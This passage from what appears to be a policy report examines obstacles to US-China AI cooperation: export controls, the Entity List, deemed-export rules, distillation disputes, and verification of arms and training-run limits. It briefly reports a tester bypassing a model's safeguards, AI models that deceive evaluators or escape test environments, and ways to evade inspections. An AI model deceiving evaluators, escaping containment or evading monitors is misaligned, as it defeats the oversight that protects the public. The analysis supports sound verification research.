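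Neither new body has such powers. The panel can publish findings and the dialogue can discuss them, but neither can inspect a company or forbid a model. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the bodies might become, or who would influence them. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese scientists, so specialists from both countries will write its reports together.

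China gave up little by supporting the UN bodies, for the same reason that the United States lost little by opposing them. The test of China's support would be a finding that Beijing disliked, such as one that Chinese developers were publishing the weights of dangerous models.

### When one rival founds the body

The Partnership on AI and WAICO both offered a rival membership on terms it could only accept or decline. American companies had written the Partnership's tenets before Baidu joined, and 29 governments had signed WAICO's agreement four months before China's ambassador invited the United States. China's Foreign Ministry can reply that WAICO is open to any state, and in November it again urged countries not to form exclusive blocs, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. But the Partnership was open too, and Baidu's experience suggests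 that openness gives rivals little reason to take part.

However, an international body can win support from its founder's rivals. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, at the height of the Cold War. Soviet diplomats were suspicious at first, but they helped negotiate its statute, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to stay after both countries joined in 1957. The UN has its headquarters in New York, on terms that Washington did much to write, but China now praises it while the United States objects to it.

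By this standard, SC 42 comes closest of the AI bodies to being shared. Its rules give neither country a veto, and people from both have held its important posts. WAICO would come closer if its members let countries that join later amend the agreement, or chose a secretary-general from a country that does not depend on Chinese technology. The choice of leaders will show how far China is willing to share control. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but who sets the agenda matters just as much.

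The two camps also overlap. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed WAICO's agreement and had earlier joined GPAI, the body based on democratic values. They could carry a testing method or a draft standard from one to the other without Washington or Beijing having to join anything. Exchanging observers would be another modest step. WAICO's Council could admit an American observer, and the network of safety institutes could invite a Chinese one in return. Neither government would have to promise anything, but each would hear directly what the other was telling its partners.

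## Laws and policies that stand in the way

Neither government forbids its citizens to cooperate with the other side on AI, but each restricts the transfer of certain chips, software, data and knowledge. These rules do the most harm to joint research, where scientists may find out halfway through a project that it involves something restricted. They barely affect the weapons talks in Geneva, because diplomats there exchange drafts, not technology. Members of shared bodies such as the Partnership on AI can meet freely but sometimes have to be careful what they tell each other.

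### Chips and rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters need a licence to sell them to a buyer in China, or to a firm anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there, as BIS (2026) reminded companies in May.

Nvidia may not sell its strongest chips, Blackwell and Rubin, to China. Since January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security has considered applications to sell the older H200 there case by case. The seller must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed older chips to China in the quarter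 to 25 October. It stopped shipping them in November without explaining why, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Chinese companies had also been renting chips they could not buy, for example by logging in from China to Nvidia hardware in a Malaysian data centre. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses this for AI. Anyone who supplies or runs such a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H200 chips. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

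The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that computing power on this scale can train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. The government has a good case that the old rule made little sense, since a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips its developer owns. But the controls have also leaked. A study cited by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

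Safety research needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, and few tests would come near the limit. But BIS adds up the computing power that all Chinese customers use at one site. A safety team in Beijing that rents eight chips may lose them if a Chinese technology giant rents thousands at the same data centre and the owner cannot get a licence. A Chinese laboratory that is short of chips also has to choose between building models and testing them, and commercial pressure favours building.

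The diplomatic damage has probably been greater. Export controls dominated the Geneva talks on AI in 2024, and BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the AI talks with China, so the official offering to exchange testing methods was also responsible for the newest restriction. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Trump defended his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had been slower to tighten controls, saying Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China.

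American export controls are one obstacle to cooperation on AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The controls may make broader cooperation harder, but they did not prevent those talks.

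### The Entity List

The Entity List names organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. For most Chinese AI organisations on it, suppliers need a licence to send any item that American export rules cover, even an ordinary laptop. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses these licences by default. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so university lawyers tend to be cautious.

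The US Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names, includes Chinese organisations that had taken part in AI safety work. The US government added Zhipu AI, which had signed the Seoul safety commitments, in January 2025. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to host the 2024 meeting where scientists wrote the Beijing red lines. It accused both of helping to modernise China's military, and both rejected the accusation.

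In principle, signing a safety pledge should not protect a company from export law. As defenders of the US export restriction list would point out, an organisation can worry sincerely about runaway AI and still work for the army. But a Chinese company deciding whether to sign the next pledge will notice that the last one brought no benefit in Washington.

Export controls also disrupted standards committees after the US government added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. American engineers were unsure whether they could discuss technical details in meetings that Huawei attended, and some stayed silent, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share less sensitive technology with Huawei for writing standards, and in 2022 it extended the permission to the rest of the list. The exception allows the SC 42 committee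 on AI standards to continue its work but does not cover joint research.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend US export restrictions to any company that listed organisations own by half or more, even if the company itself is not listed. The United States suspended the rule in exchange for China's suspension of new limits on rare earths, and in November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). If the rule returns, an American university will have to check who owns each Chinese partner before it shares anything the controls cover.

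### Exports that never leave the country

Under the American deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A professor may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese doctoral student how a piece of equipment works. The rule exempts permanent residents.

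The rule exists because people take their know-how with them when they move. A student who learns to make an advanced chip in Texas can make one in Shanghai, even if no hardware is exported. Universities can still function because the rules exempt published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The research exemption lasts only while the researchers are free to publish, so they lose it if a sponsor can veto publication to protect a trade secret or national security.

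The government first used these rules on an AI model on 12 June 2026, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users had both models back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

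The government based its case on a demonstration that a tester could get around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

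Whoever was right about the flaws, the order was much broader than the danger from China required. Commerce relied on a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, including China, but applied it to citizens of every country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a control on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Many safety researchers at American companies are Chinese citizens, and they are often the ones with ties to laboratories in both countries. A company that expects another such order has a reason to keep them off its most sensitive safety work.

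The law's current scope is also uncertain. BIS's November 2026 rule removed model weights from the general control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government can still restrict a particular model overnight by letter, as it did in June, so a company planning a joint test with a Chinese partner cannot know whether the test will remain legal.

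### Copied models and open models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation. Beijing calls such accusations groundless.

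The American companies argue that a model trained on their models' answers may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards, because the copier chooses which answers to use. If so, this practice, called distillation, is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. But the defences against it also obstruct outside testers. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher sends it thousands of systematic questions and records the replies. To the company, this can look much like copying, especially if the questions come from Beijing. Anthropic has refused to serve companies under Chinese majority ownership since September 2025, and OpenAI does not offer its models in China.

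On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models with published weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, the news site The Record reported. They worry that American businesses are coming to depend on software from a rival country and would need years to replace it. Companies such as Airbnb already use these models.

The recommendation is not law, and it concerns using Chinese models more than studying them. But a broad ban on using them in federally funded work could stop American researchers from running the models that scientists in both countries can most easily examine together. An exemption for testing would avoid this with few drawbacks.

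### Government science

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to its spending laws since 2011, bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. To get an exception, either agency must certify, in consultation with the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of transferring technology with security or economic implications and will not include officials directly involved in human rights abuses.

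Wolf wanted to stop China from gaining military technology through civilian space projects, and China's space programme does have close ties to its armed forces. The amendment also restricts the White House science office, which has a leading role in American AI policy. In 2011 Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on a dialogue with Chinese officials. The office can attend multilateral meetings, and the Treasury and the State Department are free to talk to China. The amendment therefore does not block the AI channel agreed in September 2026, though it makes it harder for the president's science advisers to take part. Exceptions are possible, and NASA obtained one so that its researchers could apply to study rocks that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back from the Moon.

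The other restriction comes from the narrowing of a science agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The two governments let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it that December for five years. It now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Supporters of the change argued that the old agreement had helped China catch up, but much of the work under it was in public health. In the 1990s, American and Chinese scientists followed nearly 250,000 women in China and showed that folic acid tablets prevent serious birth defects. Joint research on AI safety could also benefit people everywhere, but government scientists in the two countries now have no agreement that covers it. Universities can still cooperate without one.

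### China's restrictions

Chinese rules are vaguer than American ones, which can make them more restrictive. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations need government approval to send "important data" abroad, and the category includes anything that could endanger national security or economic stability if it leaked. Lawmakers widened the anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase that could describe most of the serious research on dangerous AI.

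Chinese officials defend these laws by pointing to American surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, and to the risk that foreign governments could use Chinese data against China. Since March 2024, China has let researchers send data from academic cooperation abroad without a security review, provided it contains no personal information or "important data". A researcher who tests a Chinese model's safety must therefore judge whether evidence that the model can help an attacker is important data, and faces the penalty for judging wrongly.

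Beijing also limits where its experts go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit that February. Officials feared that travelers to the United States might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. These limits hinder cooperation because most joint papers begin with personal contact, and scientists who cannot travel can seldom serve on the committees of foreign bodies.

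China's AI plan called for military-civil fusion, the integration of civilian and military research. Under this policy, Chinese laboratories cannot promise that the army will never see their results, although it does not forbid cooperation. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Since 2020, the United States has responded to military-civil fusion by refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support it, and it revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months.

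China can fairly reply that American AI companies work for the Pentagon and that American universities have done military research for decades. But an American university can refuse a Pentagon contract, and some have. In China the Party sets the policy, and a laboratory has little room to decline. The visa rule is still a crude response, because consulates judge applicants by where they studied rather than what they plan to work on.

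China has retaliated with restrictions of its own. In April 2025 it introduced export controls on some rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and that October it greatly widened them (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). It has paused the October measures until 10 January 2027. It has also suspended export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against 11 firms on its "unreliable entity list", according to Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. Beijing presents such steps as a defence of its legitimate interests, and they helped bring about the pause in the Affiliates Rule.

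Most of these measures affect manufacturers, but China's unreliable entity list can stop research too. In October 2025 China added TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they work, and banned Chinese organisations from cooperating with it or sending it data. Both countries' pauses expire on the same day in January, so a trade dispute could bring back their restrictions on research partners at the same time.

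### One safety test under both sets of rules

Suppose a university in California and a Beijing laboratory on the Entity List want to measure how well AI agents can break into computer networks. The open part of their test simulates a company network with well-known weaknesses, and the secret part uses unpublished software flaws. They need the secret part because a model may have learned the well-known weaknesses during training, and could then score well without showing any skill at finding new ones.

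| Step | American rules | Chinese rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discuss published research at a conference in Singapore | Lawful | Lawful, if the employer approves the trip |
| Write the open part together and publish it | Lawful, if nobody can veto publication | Usually lawful; approval needed if it contains important data |
| Run the laboratory's downloadable model in California | Lawful | Lawful |
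| Send the laboratory a computer | Licence needed, normally refused | Lawful |
| Show the university's unpublished commercial code to a visiting employee of the laboratory | Licence needed, normally refused | Lawful, if the employer approves the visit |
| Send unpublished software flaws to Beijing | Licence needed, normally refused | Lawful to receive; passing them on is restricted |
| Send unpublished software flaws to California | Lawful to receive | Barred, unless the recipient makes the software |
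| Pay for the work with a NASA grant | Barred without a certified exception | Lawful |

Despite the blacklist, the partners need no licence to design the open part of the project together, test published models or write a joint paper. They would still need legal advice, and many universities would refuse at that point because the project brings them little money and a mistake could be a crime.

Both countries' rules prevent them from sharing secret test results. A dangerous test is safest when few people can see it, but American law exempts research from its restrictions because the results are public. Keeping the flaws secret removes the exemption, and publishing them would help criminals. Since 2021, China has banned sending unpublished flaws to foreigners, for the similar reason that a foreign intelligence service could use them. Each government also has reason to suspect that the other's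 spies would want the list of flaws.

Each partner could write its own secret part of the test and compare only the scores with the other. Neither would need a licence, because the flaws would never cross the border. The two governments might do the same with tests for biological-weapon knowledge.

The US Commerce Department could help by extending its export-control exception for standards work to safety testing, with a short list of what researchers may share. A laboratory in Beijing would still need the Chinese government's permission to respond.

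## Checking whether the other side complies

Two laboratories that exchange only test scores have to trust each other's figures. Scientists can accept this because a false score does limited damage. If a government gives up a weapon or holds back an AI model because its rival has promised to do the same, it will want proof that the rival has kept its promise.

Cold War negotiators could ask for proof of compliance because missiles are large and slow to build. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, and inspectors sometimes had to tell whether a closed canister held a banned missile or a legal one of similar size. The banned type carried three warheads and the legal type one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this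 with AI, where experts have no physical measurement that shows in advance what a system will do.

A weapon's autonomy is in its software, which a crew can change overnight without altering anything an outsider could see. Even the owner may not know what the software does, and a rival government would know less. The Future Society, which studies AI policy, found that governments buying such weapons often cannot independently check the functions that affect targeting.

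### What an inspector could see of a weapon

China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics it lists. An inspector visiting an air base could confirm only one of them, lethality.

| Characteristic | What an inspector could observe | What would stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | Warheads, bomb bays and weapon mountings | Very little |
| No human intervention | A control station and a radio link | Whether the weapon can also attack without them |
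| Impossible to stop | A demonstration in which the crew recalls the weapon | Whether engineers remove the recall command later |
| Kills regardless of target | Trials against dummy soldiers and civilians | What it does in conditions nobody tried |
| Learns beyond expectation | Whether the program has changed since the last visit, if the owner gives access to it | What the weapon learns during a single flight |

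A weapon meets the definition only if it has all five characteristics, so a government could get one cleared by showing inspectors a working recall command. Its engineers could delete the command as soon as the inspectors left.

Inspecting the software would not solve this. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would find it far too intrusive and could load a different version soon afterwards. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has places to attach weapons. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up.

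### Sealed records of each attack

After an attack, inspectors could instead check whether a person had ordered it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes how this might work.

Each control station would record every attack in a file, which the army would keep. The file would contain what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and identification codes for the operator and the responsible commander. A separate device, called a glass box because its design would be public, would run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code called a hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The glass box would store the hash with the time of the order and send it to a second box on the weapon, which would record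 when the weapon fired. An international body would collect the hashes during inspections.

If an operator ordered a strike at 14:02:05 and the weapon fired at 14:02:07, inspectors could ask for the file months later, when it no longer had any military value. They would run the same calculation on it and compare the result with the code they already held. If the army had edited the video in the meantime, the result would not match the code. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than the army had operators for. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remote attacks.

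A matching code proves that nobody changed the file after the box sealed it, but the file may have been misleading from the start. An army could film a soldier pressing a button while the software made the choice, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave the command. An exhausted operator who approved every target the computer suggested would also leave a record that appeared to show full compliance.

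The scheme covers only weapons that carry the boxes. An army could hide some drones, or keep a second version of the software for a major war. Gubrud and Altmann answered in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need large trials, which are hard to conceal. That argument is probably weaker now that engineers can do much of their testing in simulation.

Jamming is a more basic difficulty, because the enemy could block the recorded order that each attack needs. Loitering munitions are a smaller problem, because they destroy the box that holds their data when they hit the target. Altmann proposes that they transmit the data just before impact, but the rules for this still need working out.

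The records would also not settle what counts as human control. If an operator sent a munition to look for a type of tank, the records would show that. Gubrud and Altmann would call this a violation because they want a person to choose every target, but the Chinese and American positions might both allow it.

Altmann acknowledged in 2024 that researchers still had to study cheating systematically and to build and test the equipment. The two countries could try the method without a treaty by letting an intermediary hold the codes. A government falsely accused of letting a machine kill someone could then release its file and prove that nobody had altered it.

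Some weapons bans survive without checks. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, which states regularly respect. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and its researchers consider these especially fragile when trust declines. Armies can easily do without blinding lasers, but they may come to think that autonomous drones decide wars, which would make an unchecked promise not to use them much harder to believe.

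### How many chips a very large model needs

Training a large AI model requires many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. Two of the eight would prohibit any run above 10²⁷ operations.

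A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so we assume they average 40% of that rate. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations per chip

10²⁷ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 320,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, so 320,000 would draw about 320 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Nobody can easily hide that in one place. Lower limits are much harder to enforce:

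| Limit on one run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Appearance from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 320 MW | An obvious industrial site |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | A data centre with large cooling equipment |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | Easy to confuse with other commercial buildings |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | A few shipping containers |

Two of the proposals set their limits at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations. Satellite images reveal data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, but at sites below about 10 megawatts this equipment looks like that on a hospital or supermarket. One automated method found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, including one of 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

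A side that wanted to cheat could use fewer chips and train for longer. With 10,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost eight years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. With 100,000 chips, it would take about nine and a half months. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site of that size would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit, because they let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. If the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds every year, the 320,000 chips would become about 36,000 after two years, 12,000 after three and 4,000 after four. By then the run would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to search many more buildings. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres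 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Developers can also spread a training run across many sites. They normally keep the chips together because the chips constantly exchange results during training, but newer methods need less exchange. The same 320,000 chips could be split among 320 buildings of 1,000 each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspectors to limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that the chips could run models for users but not train a large model together.

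### Counting the chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory until it reached a registered data centre. Inspectors would then not have to search for those chips later. China's own chip factories would have to accept the same inspections, and Beijing would probably hesitate to rely on records from Taiwan.

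Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million worldwide and identified which companies owned 15.7 million of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is three times as many as the run of 10²⁷ operations needs.

Counting chips by country is also misleading because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The American export rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A US-China agreement would need the same information, though China is unlikely to want only the United States to hold it. Tracing chips can take years, even for a government with legal powers. The Commerce Department began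 investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026.

### Notice, logs and inspectors

A modest agreement would require only advance notice of large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer tells its government or an international body, and the company renting out the chips confirms this before switching them on. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines an American-Chinese agreement of this kind. Missing an undeclared run would be less serious than missing a breach of a limit, because neither country would have stopped its own work in return. But notice mostly helps whichever country is behind, so the leader has less reason to sign.

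To check a declaration, inspectors must confirm that the declared run was as described and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like electricity use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but the technical methods will probably remain possible to cheat until engineers solve a long list of problems.

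For the first task, chips could produce attested logs, which record what they ran and carry a digital signature the owner cannot forge. The developer would also seal hashes of the model and its training data at intervals. Inspectors would later repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches and the inspectors repeated 60, they would have only about a 5% chance of missing all the false ones, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. This assumes that repeating a false stretch always exposes it.

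Repeating the run requires access to the developer's secrets, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing it in a neutral data centre that both sides have checked and jointly guard. The computers would report only whether the run followed the rules. The inspectors could also keep their own tests secret.

Measuring electricity use helps with the second task. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among declared work for users. After a day, the best method of hiding it escaped detection in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computing. The run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore need either about 620,000 chips instead of 320,000 or nearly twice the time.

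On-site inspectors would make cheating harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests borrowing a method from START, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, under which inspectors watched factory gates. At a data centre, they would watch the doors and install cameras so that nobody could add or remove chips. According to the review, this should be feasible in under two years. The draft treaty would also require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, since chips without power are the easiest to check.

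Every such measure reveals information to the other side. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed to tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Inspectors in an AI data centre could similarly learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites serve its military. An article in War on the Rocks adds that future AI may extract secrets from records that seem harmless today.

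Experts disagree about whether compliance checks can be built into chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. They judge verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to be "very limited" now and expect it to remain "limited" in five years. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, likewise concludes that preparation could make the problems of checking AI similar to those that nuclear negotiators managed. This preparation has to come before any serious limit, since neither government is likely to accept one that it cannot check.

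### Who is building the tools

Engineers have begun to test parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which taps the cables of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing similar equipment with a government-funded team that tries to defeat it and publishes the failures. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Amodo supplied an H200 and sensors to record the current the chip drew. The recordings include training hidden inside work that was declared as serving users. A data centre with 100,000 chips and a dishonest owner would be a much harder test.

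The charity OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have also shown that organisations can run an agreed program on each other's private data without seeing the data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks the method is good enough for commercial use, but would not count on the underlying chip technology to withstand a determined American or Chinese attack.

Most of this published engineering comes from American and British institutions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urges Washington to speed up this work in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The list also recommends extending the American lead over China, which will not reassure anyone in Beijing who suspects that verification is another way to hold China back.

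Published Chinese work is more often about policy. In a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Sun Chenghao writes that difficult verification and a lack of trust hinder talks on military AI, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. An agreement could use this power. But no outside evaluator has a right to stay in a Chinese laboratory while it trains a model, and in the United States such a right is still only a proposal. Each government would also have to convince the other that its inspectors were honest, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

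American and Soviet scientists set a precedent for joint work on verification in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. American and Chinese engineers could run a much less sensitive test, such as training a small public model on a rack of chips in Singapore while one team tries to hide extra computation and the other tries to find it.

### Measures that need no checking

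Some forms of cooperation are useful even if the other side cheats. A government that receives a warning about an escaped AI agent can search its own networks for the agent. If the warning never comes, the government is usually no worse off than it was without a channel. A laboratory that reads about a new safety method can try it on its own models without knowing whether the inventor uses it.

In the same Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a short standard message for AI incidents. It would give the time of the event, the sectors affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, any signs of disguise, and the steps taken to contain it. It would be used to establish whether something dangerous is happening and still spreading, leaving blame for later. Such a message can be wrong without anyone having broken a promise. The emergency mechanism that Scott Bessent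 and He Lifeng discussed in September was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, suggests that the two countries make their labels for AI-generated video compatible, so that software in one country can read the origin of a clip made in the other. The Tsinghua centre and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, which have already produced reports on the meaning of AI terms.

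These measures do not prevent either government from building anything. The two governments could begin announcing large training runs voluntarily in the same way, with neither relying on the other's list. The lists would need to be checked once one government slowed its own work because the other had announced no runs.

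## The arguments for and against cooperating with a rival

A government that holds back an AI model because its rival has promised to do the same is taking a risk, and voluntary lists of training runs do not remove it. The argument for taking that risk, or the smaller one of sharing a safety test, depends on four premises:

1. Some outcomes would harm both countries.
2. Some measures make those outcomes less likely without giving either country an advantage.
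3. Each side can check that the other complies, or complying is in each side's own interest anyway.
4. Each government can deliver what it promises.

The premises may hold for one measure and fail for another. An incident channel depends little on the last two, whereas a limit on training runs requires all four.

### Harm to both countries

Few people in either country deny that an uncontrolled AI agent in hospital networks or an engineered pathogen would hurt both. Chinese regulators now name some of the dangers that worry American laboratories. The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators and break out of test environments, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express. The framework is non-binding guidance.

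But a government can accept that a danger is shared and still think losing to its rival is worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates this with an American government close to building superintelligence. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of the machine if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it stops. A Chinese superintelligence would leave America facing either an uncontrolled machine or an all-powerful China. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, even though it knows it is risking everyone's survival.

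The best reply is that the 20% chance of China building the machine depends partly on what America does. Holding back becomes the safer choice once that chance falls below 10%, and an agreement with inspectors might achieve that. Katzke and Futerman also argue from the racers' own assumption that the system could overpower a nuclear state. Such a system would be just as dangerous to its owner if control failed, and a rival who saw it coming might attack the data centres before anyone finished it.

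Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so the argument cannot settle whether to build superintelligence. The argument matters much less for smaller dangers, since neither government gains when a hacking agent escapes.

### Relative gains

Even a measure that helps both countries may help one of them more. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, expressed this worry about relative gains as a formula in 1988:

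*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

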